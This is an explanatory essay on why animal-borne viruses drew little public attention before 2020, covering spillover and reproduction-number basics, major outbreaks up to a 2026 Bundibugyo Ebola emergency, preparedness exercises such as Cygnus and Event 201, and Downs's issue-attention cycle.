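# Public attention to pandemic risk: why viruses from animals were neglected before 2020 and what changed afterwards

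## Background: animal viruses, outbreaks and ways to measure attention

Pandemic risk is the chance that an infection will spread across much of the world and sicken or kill many people. Many of the viruses that might do this live in other animals. A zoonosis is an infection that people can catch from other animals. Spillover is the passage of a virus from its usual animal host into a person or another species, whether or not it spreads further. Since Ebola first appeared in 1976, several such viruses have caused international alarm, and concern has usually faded once the outbreak ended. COVID-19 followed, with about seven million official deaths by March 2024, according to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* (Abdi and Issack, 2026).

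About 60 percent of all human infections originate in animals, according to Weiss and Sankaran's *Emergence of epidemic diseases* (2022). They add that exotic sources get too much emphasis, because many zoonoses come from wild species that live close to people, such as rats and bats. According to the review *Spillover*, Gavotte and colleagues counted ten contradictory definitions of "spillover" in 2023, some of which cover cholera caught from water.

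### From an animal to a pandemic

An animal virus has to get through several barriers before it infects a person. The first barrier in *Ecological countermeasures to prevent pathogen spillover and subsequent pandemics* is geographic. The animal's range must overlap with places people use, or something must connect them. The animal's immune system normally keeps the virus at low levels, though hunger or loss of habitat can make the animal shed more of it. A person must then be exposed to the virus through a bite, droppings, a blood-feeding insect or another animal that carries it, such as livestock. Li and Tay (2026) point out in *Why emerging infectious diseases are becoming more complex in the twenty-first century* that even then the virus may fail to enter human cells or multiply well in them.

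Some animals are much more likely than others to be sources of human disease. *Origins of major human infectious diseases* (Wolfe, Dunavan and Diamond, 2007) argues that the odds are higher for animals that are numerous, often infected, often in contact with people and closely related to us. Chimpanzees are rare and seldom meet people, yet they gave us AIDS because they are such close relatives. Rodents are distant relatives, but they live in our houses in large numbers and probably gave us plague and typhus. Elephants are distant relatives, scarce and seldom encountered, and have given us no known established disease.

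Many viruses can infect people without being able to cause an epidemic. *A complete catalogue of human-infective RNA viruses* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists 239 species known by the end of 2024 to infect people. RNA viruses, which include influenza, Ebola and the coronaviruses, carry their genes as RNA instead of DNA. People catch 147 of the listed species only from animals. Another 32 pass from person to person, but so far only in outbreaks that ended by themselves. The remaining 60 have caused epidemics or circulate permanently among people. Because one species can jump from animals to people thousands of times, the share of individual jumps that infect nobody else is probably far higher than the 62 percent of species that do not spread between people. The catalogue also counts influenza A once, among the 60, although bird strains such as H5N1 hardly ever pass between people.

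The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and it explains why most chains of infection die out. If R0 is 0.9, the first patient infects 0.9 people on average, those infect 0.81, those 0.73, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 cases, including the first. Any outbreak with an R0 below 1 ends by itself. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the same formula for all such outbreaks, and for an R0 of 0.1 it yields 1.1 cases. When R0 is above 1, an epidemic is possible but not certain. In the paper's model, a virus with an R0 of 2 that arrives in one person still dies out by chance half the time. If it arrives in five people, the chance that it dies out falls to 1 in 32.

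Monkeypox, since renamed mpox, is an example of a disease with a low reproduction number. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) used surveillance from 1980 to 1984 in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo) to estimate an R0 of 0.30, which makes the average chain of transmission 1.4 cases long. Most patients infected nobody and a few infected several, so a hundred chains still had about a 5 percent chance of including one with 17 or more cases. An alarming cluster of a dozen patients may therefore occur without any change in the virus.

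Long periods without an epidemic, by contrast, make the risk look too low, because viruses evolve. Arinaminpathy and McLean treat each spillover as an independent event with the same small, unknown chance of causing an epidemic. After 100 spillovers without an epidemic, that chance could still be as high as 0.7 percent, since at that rate there is an even chance of seeing no epidemic in 100 spillovers. The next 100 would then also have an even chance of causing one. Further spillovers without an epidemic lower this upper limit only slowly and never to zero. H5N1 passed 100 human cases in June 2005, and by this reasoning we have learned little from the scattered cases since then about whether the virus can adapt to people.

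How much warning people get before an epidemic depends on how the virus adapts to humans. If it adapts step by step, it spends time just below the threshold for sustained spread and causes large clusters that die out, which people might notice. If it needs several mutations together before it spreads any better, there may be no warning. In one simulation of this second kind by Arinaminpathy and McLean, the virus spilled over into people 6,173 times before the epidemic began, and only 0.16 percent of the outbreaks had exceeded two cases. They chose the mutation rates for illustration, so the 6,173 figure is not a forecast for any real virus. The H5N1 clusters in Indonesia were consistent with both patterns.

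A virus does not have to mutate to cause much larger outbreaks than before. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues classed Ebola among the infections that spread between people for only a few rounds before dying out, which fit its record at the time. The West African epidemic that began about six years later probably started from a single spillover, according to *A Unified Framework for the Infection Dynamics of Zoonotic Spillover and Spread*. R0 depends not only on the virus but also on crowding, travel, burial customs and how soon a clinic notices something unusual, so a virus that dies out in a village can spread in a city.

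International spread, the last link, depends heavily on where in the body a virus grows, as two coronaviruses show. MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) has been passing from camels to people since 2012. The molecule it uses to enter cells is missing from the lining of the human upper airway, which helps to explain why it can cause severe disease deep in the lungs but spreads poorly outside hospitals. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, multiplies early in the nose and throat. People pass it on before they feel ill, and Li and Tay conclude that screening for symptoms cannot contain it. Scientists and governments still dispute whether SARS-CoV-2 reached people through natural spillover.

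### The main outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal alarm that countries created after SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), the first of the new coronavirus diseases. *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) cites the definition of a PHEIC. The event must be extraordinary, must endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and may need a coordinated international response.

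WHO applied these tests when its Director-General declared a PHEIC on 17 May 2026 over an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species of Ebola virus. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in DR Congo's Ituri province, but also 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. There was no approved vaccine or drug against this species. Two travellers with no apparent link to each other had tested positive within 24 hours in Kampala, the capital of Uganda, which established the risk to other countries. The Director-General judged that the event fell short of a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm in the same regulations.

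Declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a judgement about one event at one moment, and it is a poor measure of harm. WHO never declared a PHEIC for MERS. An Ebola epidemic began in eastern DR Congo in August 2018, but WHO did not declare a PHEIC for it until July 2019.

| Outbreak | How the virus reaches people | Did WHO declare a PHEIC? |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 1976 | From an animal, with bats suspected; then contact with the sick and the dead | No; the PHEIC did not exist yet |
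| HIV, recognised in the early 1980s | From chimpanzees (HIV-1, the main type); then sex, blood and birth | No; it spread worldwide before the PHEIC existed |
| H5N1 influenza, Hong Kong, 1997 | Close contact with infected poultry | No; the PHEIC did not exist yet |
| SARS, 2002–03 (8,098 recorded cases, 774 deaths) | From bats, by way of wild animals sold for food; then close contact between people | No; the PHEIC did not exist yet |
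| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | From pigs; then through the air and close contact | Yes, April 2009 |
| MERS, from 2012 | From camels, repeatedly; some spread in hospitals | No |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014–16 | Probably one spillover; then contact with the sick and the dead | Yes, August 2014 |
| Zika, 2015–16 | Mainly mosquito bites | Yes, February 2016 |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Through the air and close contact; first source in dispute | Yes, January 2020 |
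| Mpox, from 2022 | From infected animals; then close contact, including sex | Yes, July 2022 and August 2024 |
| H5N1 influenza in US dairy cattle, from March 2024 | Contact with infected cows | No |
| Bundibugyo Ebola, 2026 | Contact with the sick and the dead | Yes, May 2026 |

The SARS figures come from NIH (2020), the main medical research agency of the United States. Isolation and contact tracing ended that outbreak within months. By contrast, the Bundibugyo outbreak had caused 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in DR Congo by 2 December, and the PHEIC was still in force, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The country's previous record was 3,317 confirmed cases in the epidemic of 2018–20, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2026).

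### Four kinds of attention

People who complain that the world "paid no attention" to such viruses may mean that the public was not worried, that newspapers did not cover them, that scientists worked on other things or that governments spent nothing. These are separate quantities, each with its own measures.

Public attention is what ordinary people think and worry about. Pollsters ask about it directly, but mostly while a disease is in the news, so there is little polling from quieter years. Internet search records are continuous and cost little to use, but they don't show whether a search for "Ebola" came from a frightened traveller or a pupil doing homework.

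Researchers usually measure media attention by counting the stories in a news archive that mention a disease. The count gives a passing mention the same weight as a long investigation.

Research attention can be measured by counting papers or grants. Zhang and colleagues collected 32,167 papers on SARS, H1N1, Ebola and Zika from 2000 to 2019 and plotted them by year. The number of papers rose sharply after each outbreak, peaked within about two years and then fell. SARS papers peaked at 716 in 2004, the year after the outbreak ended. H1N1 papers peaked at about 2,200 in 2011, also a year after the outbreak ended, and Zika papers peaked in 2018, when the epidemic had been over for more than a year. This delay is the weakness of counting papers, since a paper reflects a decision made a year or more before publication. Grants are awarded earlier, but their labels are unreliable, since a grant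 for basic coronavirus biology may or may not count as pandemic research.

In the same study, the number of Ebola papers had been falling since 2016 and did not visibly rise after WHO declared the second Ebola PHEIC in July 2019. The data stop at the end of that year, which left about five months for new work to be published, so the lack of a rise is weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears. It is still some evidence of weak interest, because the outbreak had been under way since August 2018.

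Government attention can be measured through budgets and laws. Budgets are the stronger evidence, but a large emergency sum during an outbreak can hide a cut in routine funding for laboratories and staff. Laws are easy to count and date, but a legislature can pass a law and never fund it.

The four can change separately because different people control them, on different schedules. An editor can drop a subject overnight, while a laboratory with a five-year grant keeps working on it. A health ministry may renew a contract for stockpiled drugs in a year when no newspaper mentions the disease. The public can also be badly frightened while the budget stays at the level the legislature fixed months before.

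Research attention also varied by country. Chinese researchers published the most papers on SARS and did so quickly, but their interest then declined steadily, while American researchers kept studying it for longer. Brazil put most of its effort into Zika. The United States, Britain and Germany published the most on Ebola despite being far from the outbreaks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the high death rate and early news reports of isolated cases in Britain and the United States helped cause this. If they are right, media attention in rich countries influenced what researchers there studied, and a worldwide count of papers would partly measure public fear in those countries.

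Research attention also affects the evidence about the danger, because spillovers are recorded only when someone looks for them. Li and Tay cite a 2025 review of 212 human viruses in which the timing of reported emergence partly followed improvements in diagnosis and laboratories. In the 2026 virus catalogue, Zhang and colleagues date 42 of their species to the 1960s, more than to any other decade. They date 31 to the 2000s and fewer than that to the 2010s. A jump in the number of known viruses could come from more spillover or more searching, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

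## How animal viruses became a public concern, 1930 to 2019

### Parrot fever and Karl Meyer

Armstrong (1930), in *Psittacosis*, concluded that American doctors would have missed most of the parrot fever outbreak of 1929–30 if newspapers had not written about it. He had counted 169 cases and 33 deaths for the US Public Health Service. Physicians had described the disease in the United States since 1904, but it looks much like influenza or typhoid fever, and few thought to ask about a parrot. Honigsbaum (2025), in *The Green Death*, describes three severe fevers in a family in Annapolis, Maryland, whose parrot had died by Christmas Day. Their doctor could not explain the fevers until his wife remembered a newspaper story about a theatre company in Buenos Aires and its sick parrot.

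The coverage also caused a panic. An American admiral ordered sailors to throw their pet parrots into the sea, and one city's health commissioner told owners to wring their birds' necks, according to Jill Lepore's 2009 essay, excerpted by the history site Bunk. President Herbert Hoover banned parrot imports on 24 January 1930. Cases stayed rare, and parrot fever soon became something of a joke, as Howard recounts in *Parrot Fever*. But eleven employees of the government's Hygienic Laboratory caught the disease during the investigation, and one died. The publicity strengthened the case for better facilities, and in May a new law turned the laboratory into the National Institute of Health, with money for two buildings and the power to fund research fellowships.

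Karl Friedrich Meyer, a Swiss-born veterinary pathologist in San Francisco, worked on psittacosis long after newspapers had stopped covering it. In December 1931 three elderly women fell ill at a coffee club in Grass Valley, California, and died. Their doctors suspected typhoid, dysentery and "toxic pneumonia". Meyer told the local health officer to look for a parrot, and the officer found one live parakeet and another already buried. As Honigsbaum explains in *In search of sick parrots* (2014), the live bird came from Los Angeles, where many people were breeding parakeets in their backyards to get through the Depression. Meyer offered to certify clean aviaries if the breeders gave him 10 to 20 percent of their birds to kill and examine. By 1934 he had tested nearly 30,000 parakeets and certified 185 aviaries.

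Many of the infected birds looked healthy. Meyer imported 200 wild parakeets from Australia, expecting them to be free of the disease, and found that they carried it too. The Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet then detected it in 50 of 274 local birds. According to Honigsbaum's *'Tipping the Balance'* (2016), the two men concluded that birds caught the infection in the nest and usually came to little harm, but that crowding and stress could make them shed large amounts of the microbe, a bacterium that they called a virus. The danger to people therefore depended on how dealers shipped and kept the birds. Meyer reasoned similarly about a brain infection of horses in California, where irrigation had turned desert into farmland and bred the mosquitoes that carried the virus.

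Meyer called the animal kingdom a "reservoir of disease" in 1931, and his approach later became known as disease ecology, the study of infections as relations between microbes, their hosts and their environment. Biologists have since dropped his belief that parasites tend to become harmless to their hosts over time. Models since the 1980s have shown that a microbe can thrive while making its host very ill, if that helps it spread. His practical advice held up better, but shippers often ignored it and kept crowding birds into pens, and outbreaks continued into the 1950s.

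### The expected end of infectious disease

Many people in medicine expected infections to disappear. In 1927 Thurman Rice, a professor of sanitary science, predicted an end to sickness itself in his book *The Conquest of Disease*. American statistics seemed to support at least part of this prediction. Infections caused at least 37 percent of deaths in the United States in 1900, 6.8 percent in 1950 and 2.8 percent in 1989, according to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg in *Crowded at the Summit* (1993). Researchers moved to cancer, heart disease and psychiatric illness. But Lederberg pointed out that most of the world's people had never been free of malaria, tuberculosis and diarrhoeal disease.

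Donald Henderson, who led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, recalled that in 1969 the US Surgeon General, William Stewart, had called infectious disease in the country a "marginal" problem. The literary scholar Priscilla Wald reports Henderson's recollection in *Contagious* (2008). Writers often credit Stewart with a much stronger remark about closing the book on infectious disease, but Brad Spellberg and Bonnie Taylor-Blake searched for evidence that he said it and reported in 2013 that they had found none. The milder remark was a fair description of American deaths in 1969 but a poor guide to the future, because HIV was already spreading unnoticed.

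### AIDS and the idea of the emerging infection

In 1981, the year doctors recognised AIDS, Richard Krause of the National Institutes of Health published a book warning that microbes remained a threat, but it reached few people until AIDS had become a world epidemic. On 1 May 1989 more than 200 scientists and public health experts attended a conference on "emerging viruses", a term that its chair, the virologist Stephen Morse, had coined. King (2002), in *Security, Disease, Commerce*, treats the meeting as the start of a decade-long campaign. Specialists already knew about HIV, Ebola and the rodent-borne hantaviruses as separate problems, but Morse, Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues proposed that these diseases had common causes and needed a common response.

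Most later writers use the definition in Morse (1995), which describes an emerging infection as one that has newly appeared in a population, or one that existed before but is rapidly increasing in incidence or geographic range. Morse divided emergence into two steps. A microbe first enters a new host population, often from another species, and then establishes itself there and spreads further. Different human activities may cause the two steps. In Argentina, converting grassland to maize fields favoured a rodent that carried a haemorrhagic fever, and human cases rose as maize farming expanded. HIV probably first infected people in a rural area, and it became a pandemic because people moved to cities and travelled along highways and air routes.

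The definition is broad. Morse's examples include a stomach bacterium that had probably been widespread long before anyone recognised it, and toxic shock syndrome, which he linked to highly absorbent tampons. An infection can therefore count as emerging just because doctors have started to notice it. Counts of known viruses have the same problem.

In 1992 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, published *Emerging Infections*, a report by a committee that Lederberg chaired with the epidemiologist Robert Shope. The committee attributed emerging infections to migration, crowded cities, war, dam building, deforestation and fast travel, among other causes. King groups its recommendations under four headings: surveillance of outbreaks, training and basic research, vaccine and drug development, and better coordination between health institutions. Lederberg's summary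 adds public education and the control of disease-carrying insects. Hardly any of these measures would have changed the farming, building or trade that the committee had identified as causes. In 1990 Morse had proposed "microbial impact assessments", which were closer to prevention at source, but he was still describing them as a proposal in *Viral Traffic on the Move*, a 2003 article in Issues in Science and Technology.

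The surveillance half of the programme did well. In 1994 Morse and others started ProMED-mail, an open email list for reporting outbreaks. By 2003 it had about 30,000 subscribers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, launched the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, and WHO set up a division for these diseases. In 1996 the editors of 36 medical journals in 21 countries agreed to devote all or part of an issue to them.

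The public learned about emerging viruses mainly from popular books and films. In October 1992 the *New Yorker* published Richard Preston's article about an Ebola virus that had killed laboratory monkeys in a quarantine building in Reston, Virginia. The virus infected several people who handled the animals but made none of them ill. According to Wald, Lederberg had leaked the story to Preston. When Preston asked Morse whether a virus could wipe out humanity, Morse doubted it but said the death of one person in three could be almost as bad. Preston turned the article into *The Hot Zone* (1994). The journalist Laurie Garrett hurried to finish *The Coming Plague* so it would appear at the same time, and reviewers often discussed the two books together. The film *Outbreak* followed in 1995 and opened with a quotation from Lederberg. Many scientists thought the public attention justified Preston's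 gore, because they believed governments and doctors had grown complacent.

### Three explanations for the alarm

Ebola frightened many Americans in the 1990s, although it made none of them ill at home. *The making of a germ panic, then and now* (2000), by the historian Nancy Tomes, compares the late twentieth century with the period from 1900 to 1940, when Americans were also intensely anxious about germs. Both periods had expanding markets, new transport networks and mass immigration, and in both, new kinds of journalism, advertising and entertainment spread the fear. Parrot fever fits this account well, because it was a foreign disease that arrived through the pet trade, in a parrot given as a Christmas present. Tomes also found that people in the later period were more pessimistic, because they worried about the environment and trusted government and experts less. Her comparison helps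 to explain why germs frightened people at these times in particular, but she describes the later panic as clearly a response to AIDS and other real outbreaks.

King was more interested in how a scientific concern got money and official support. He called the campaign's shared beliefs the "emerging diseases worldview", and argued that its supporters persuaded officials in Washington by presenting foreign outbreaks as threats to American security and trade. They had a practical reason to do this, because Congress had repeatedly cut public health funding, while the Defense Department had money and ran the best overseas laboratories. In April 2000 the Clinton administration formally designated HIV/AIDS a threat to national security.

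King also compared this worldview with the public health of the colonial era. European empires had mostly tried to keep disease out with quarantines and cordons around infected places. The new campaigners thought that air travel had made this hopeless, and wanted a worldwide surveillance network to spot outbreaks before they reached the United States, with American companies supplying drugs and vaccines. Poor countries appeared in these plans mainly as sources of dangerous diseases. King's account helps explain the 1992 recommendations, since an American agency can pay for laboratories and vaccines much more easily than it can change farming in another country. He did not claim to explain the whole appeal of the idea, and his evidence comes from documents by its advocates, who might have stressed security because they knew what legislators would fund.

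In what Wald calls the outbreak narrative, scientists identify a new infection, follow it through modern travel networks and finally contain it. Journalists, novelists and film-makers repeated this plot so often in the 1990s that it became a formula. The infection usually starts in a poor tropical country and becomes news when it threatens a rich one. Writers describe the virus as a cunning enemy, even after explaining that it has no intentions. According to an interview on the outbreak narrative, excerpted by Bunk, this military language undercut the message of 1989 that human practices were causing the problem and had to change, because a war needs an enemy to blame.

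These stories still include human causes, but make them much smaller. The epidemic in *Outbreak* reaches California because a man steals a monkey from a quarantine station and tries to sell it to a pet shop. The audience can blame one greedy person without thinking about the trade that brought the monkey to America. AIDS had most of the features of an outbreak narrative, as Wald observes, but it lacked the ending because nobody had contained it. SARS was contained in 2003, which may have made the formula more convincing. Wald's close reading shows that the formula was common, but finding out how many viewers or officials came to expect containment because of it would require polls or records of decisions.

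### Planning for imagined events

The sociologist and anthropologist Andrew Lakoff argues in *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared* (2008) that over three decades American officials came to see infectious disease as a problem of preparedness as well as prevention. By prevention he means ordinary public health work on diseases that are already common. For measles, a health department can count last year's cases, estimate how many a vaccination campaign would avert, and compare the benefit with the cost. It cannot do this for a smallpox attack or a new pandemic, because there are too few past cases to calculate from. In *Preparing for the Next Emergency* (2007), Lakoff writes that preparedness becomes attractive where the methods of insurance, which rely on such calculations, stop working.

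Officials therefore choose a threat, write a scenario in which it begins, act out their response and note what goes wrong. Then they try to fix the weaknesses. The main argument for this method is that nobody can wait for good statistics on rare disasters. Its main drawback is that the choice of scenario affects everything that follows, including what officials stockpile. The method also doesn't clearly show how much preparation is enough.

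Lakoff's "prevention" covers measures such as measles vaccination, which reduces the harm from a disease already circulating among people. Prevention at source, such as keeping birds in less crowded pens, would make spillover itself less likely. Most exercises start after a virus has begun to spread among people, so they are unlikely to lead anyone to spend money on less crowded pens.

Organisers design exercises to show that participants are unprepared, and the exercises nearly always do. When COVID-19 began, journalists telephoned Lakoff, assuming from the title of his book *Unprepared* (2017) that he had predicted the disaster. He told them that the title referred to the experts he had studied, who saw it as their job to warn everyone else (Clark-Barol, 2024, *Q&A with Andrew Lakoff, Author of Planning for the Wrong Pandemic*). In another interview, *Succeeding through Failure* in Public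 Books, Lakoff agreed that failure tends to justify more preparedness of the same kind. Planners find it harder to ask about causes of failure outside their field, such as inequality or public distrust of experts.

### Anthrax and bird flu as models

In the 1990s, American planners usually chose an attack as their scenario. In *Unprepared*, Lakoff describes how advocates of biodefence pointed to the secret weapons programmes of the Soviet Union and Iraq, and to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Officials rehearsed responses to smallpox and anthrax attacks, as well as to large natural epidemics. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018) reports Lakoff's view that such exercises did much to persuade American policymakers that microbes could threaten national security.

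In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached American news organisations and two senators' offices, killing five people. Morse wrote in 2003 that the threat of bioterrorism had brought public health its first substantial new money in decades, which concern about emerging infections had never done. He thought that much of the spending would also help against natural outbreaks, because in either case the first sign is likely to be sick people in emergency rooms. Better laboratories and larger teams of disease investigators are useful against almost any infection.

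A vaccine against one microbe is much less flexible. The vaccines for anthrax, which does not normally pass from person to person, and smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, could not protect people against a new respiratory virus. The United States spent about two decades filling its Strategic National Stockpile with such products, and had millions of doses when COVID-19 arrived and hospitals could not get enough N95 masks. Lakoff accepts that people who moved between government and the drug companies influenced these purchases. He thinks the scenarios also mattered, because they had defined the problem in a way that made the companies' products look like the answer. He recommends favouring tools that would be useful in many kinds of emergency.

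Influenza became the other main model for pandemic planning. The bird flu virus H5N1 killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997, and from late 2003 it spread through poultry across Asia, killing more than half of the people known to have caught it. Planners feared that it would adapt to spread easily between people and cause a pandemic like the one in 1918. In November 2005 President George W. Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic influenza, and other rich countries wrote similar plans. They bought large quantities of antiviral drugs such as oseltamivir and arranged for manufacturers to make a vaccine as soon as the pandemic strain was available.

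Planners had good reasons to put influenza first. It had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and it caused another in 2009. But they could not count on another virus sharing its features. Companies make influenza vaccines every year and can adapt them within months, and drugs against it already exist. Influenza also spreads so quickly between people that many planners thought contact tracing was pointless once an epidemic was under way. A government that planned only for influenza might therefore see little need for a large testing and tracing system.

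In 2005 WHO's member states revised the International Health Regulations, the treaty that provides for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), to cover new and unknown infections. The treaty obliged countries to report dangerous events and build basic capacity for detecting them, but it didn't specify which epidemic health ministries should rehearse for.

### What the exercises found

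In October 2016, Britain held a three-day exercise called Cygnus to test its plans for an influenza pandemic. About 950 people took part, including ministers and local officials. The exercise was set in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic that was expected to kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Public Health England, the agency that ran it, concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. Local services would struggle to care for patients whom hospitals had discharged to make room, and nobody fully understood how different departments' plans fitted together. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had carried out fewer than half of the 22 recommendations from the exercise.

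Cygnus exposed weaknesses, including one in social care that proved very serious in 2020. But because it started in the seventh week, it did not test whether Britain could have stopped the virus earlier. A much smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, had come closer to testing this. Participants discussed protective equipment, contact tracing and quarantine for an imagined outbreak of MERS in England, with the recent outbreak in South Korea in mind. British officials did not build a system for tracing large numbers of contacts, whereas South Korean officials greatly expanded their testing and tracing after their country's 186 MERS cases in 2015.

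The United States ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019, with 12 states and many federal agencies. In its scenario, travellers brought an H7N9 bird flu from China that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. The draft report, dated October 2019, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. States did not know how to request supplies, and American factories could not make enough masks, ventilators or syringes. Most of these problems recurred within six months, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which left little time to fix them. The exercise's choice of influenza mattered little, because hospitals would face the same shortage of masks with a different virus.

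Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in New York on 18 October 2019, used a fictional coronavirus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security organised it with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. In the scenario, the virus passed from bats to pigs and then to farmers in Brazil, and it killed 65 million people in 18 months, partly because people with mild symptoms could spread it. The organisers probably chose a coronavirus because of SARS and MERS, and several scientists had already warned about the risk. Conspiracy theorists later took the exercise as proof that someone had planned COVID-19. The 15 players, mostly business leaders and current or former officials, discussed trade, travel, misinformation and shortages of medical supplies. They could recommend cooperation between governments and companies but could not change any country's plans.

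### The wrong pandemic and Disease X

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of preparedness, put the United States first and Britain second. But in July 2024 the former judge Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza. It was designed mainly to manage the effects of a virus that was expected to spread whatever anyone did, and it paid too little attention to preventing that spread. Ministers all but abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Officials had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that they could expand quickly, and planners had hardly considered what a lockdown would do to society.

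The UK's National Risk Register of 2017 estimated that pandemic influenza could cause 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, and that an emerging infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths, with several thousand people showing symptoms. The second estimate in effect assumed that the next new disease would spread as SARS and MERS had, mainly in hospitals and among close contacts. As a result, the government prepared for new diseases mostly by planning to treat a small number of patients with very dangerous infections in specialist units, and it had no plan for a new disease as infectious as influenza.

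Hallett criticised more than Britain's planning for "the wrong pandemic". She found that too many bodies shared responsibility, that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific advice, and that officials had failed to act on the lessons of their own exercises. In her view, Britain was badly prepared for any catastrophic emergency, and these faults would have led to deaths in an influenza pandemic too. She recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

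After the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO began to keep a list of diseases that most urgently needed research on vaccines, drugs and tests. In February 2018 it added "Disease X", which stands for a serious international epidemic caused by a microbe not yet known to make people ill. Researchers cannot develop a vaccine for an unknown microbe in advance, but they can develop a method of making vaccines that needs only the new microbe's genetic sequence to get started, and practise it on related viruses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a fund launched by governments and charities in 2017, began to pay for such methods in late 2018.

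Adding Disease X to WHO's list corrected only part of the problem, because the list was a guide for research funders. It did not require any government to store masks, train contact tracers or rehearse an outbreak other than influenza, and it did not apply to wildlife trade or farming. At the end of 2019, almost two years after the addition, Britain's pandemic strategy was still its 2011 influenza plan.

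## The issue-attention cycle and outbreak news

News about animal viruses comes in bursts, and the best-known explanation of such bursts is older than the discovery of Ebola. The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, wanted to know how long the public's new enthusiasm for the environment would last. He argued that interest in most American domestic problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle", in which people become alarmed and then bored while the problem itself changes much less. The cycle has five stages. Their length varies, but they almost always come in this order:

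1. Pre-problem stage. Something is badly wrong and a few experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people pay little attention. Conditions are usually far worse at this point than when the public takes notice.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as riots, frighten people. They also become confident that society can solve the problem quickly if it tries hard enough.
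3. Realising the cost of significant progress. People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and large sacrifices, often because the problem comes from something that benefits millions of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but they also get people to work.
4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others are bored. By now another problem is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery.
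5. Post-problem stage. The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that date from the period of alarm usually continue, and often have some effect.

Downs also claimed that problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention, effort and concern, on average, than problems the public has yet to discover. Attention to a disease can therefore fall far below its peak and still be well above its level before the outbreak. A graph has to start before the outbreak to show whether this happened.

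### Does pandemic risk fit the model?

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these generally have three features, at least to some degree. First, the problem hurts a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, much more than it hurts most people. Second, the suffering results from social arrangements that greatly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Riots held Americans' attention while television showed them every night, but interest in their causes dropped sharply when the footage stopped.

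Foreign outbreaks usually affect only a small minority of Americans directly, if any. By the end of October 2014, Ebola had dominated the news for a month, but the United States had only four laboratory-confirmed cases (Towers, Afzal and colleagues, 2015, *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*). A pandemic affects most people directly, for example by closing schools, so they don't need news coverage to remind them of it. If Downs was right about this feature, COVID-19 should have held attention longer than earlier outbreaks did.

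The evidence that outbreak news follows the issue-attention cycle is mixed. Harjuniemi (2022), in *A topic among others*, reviews research in which American coverage of COVID-19 stayed high throughout the first months and Spanish coverage stayed high in both 2020 and 2021. But Chinese coverage rose and fell in the usual way. Another study found that worldwide coverage peaked in early 2020 and then gradually declined, while infections kept rising.

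Whether pandemic risk comes from arrangements that benefit many people depends on the remedy considered. Prevention at source would cost some farmers, animal traders and developers part of their income. Masks and laboratories cost taxpayers money but do not require anyone to change how they live. Downs accepted that technology can reduce some problems with no sacrifice except money, but thought Americans were too quick to assume this of nearly every problem. By extension, his model predicts that the public would lose interest in changing the wildlife trade sooner than in vaccines.

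Outbreaks are exciting, but the continuing risk of another one mostly isn't. Downs's model is hard to apply here because he was writing about problems like poverty, which remain when the public looks away, while an outbreak often ends. Newspapers wrote less about SARS after 2003 partly because there was hardly any SARS to write about, so coverage could have fallen even if nobody had become bored. Better evidence for Downs would be a fall in coverage while many people were still dying, or a loss of interest in the next virus while the chance of one stayed the same. Most studies count stories about a single named disease, so they can only show the first.

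### Limited space and tired journalists

Downs described the cycle without saying much about what drives it. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) reports this criticism and another, that he overlooked competition from other issues. The second is a little unfair, because his fourth stage includes a new problem replacing the old one. But he gave this only a sentence or two, while the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) built a model on competition between issues.

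In the public arenas model, public attention is a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in arenas such as the news media and political institutions, and each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. Unless that capacity grows, a new problem is likely to push out another. The arenas also influence each other. A newspaper story may lead to a legislative hearing, which gives reporters another story, so a problem that has begun to attract attention can grow quickly. It then needs new drama to keep its place. A few problems become very prominent, a few more get moderate attention, and the vast majority get very little.

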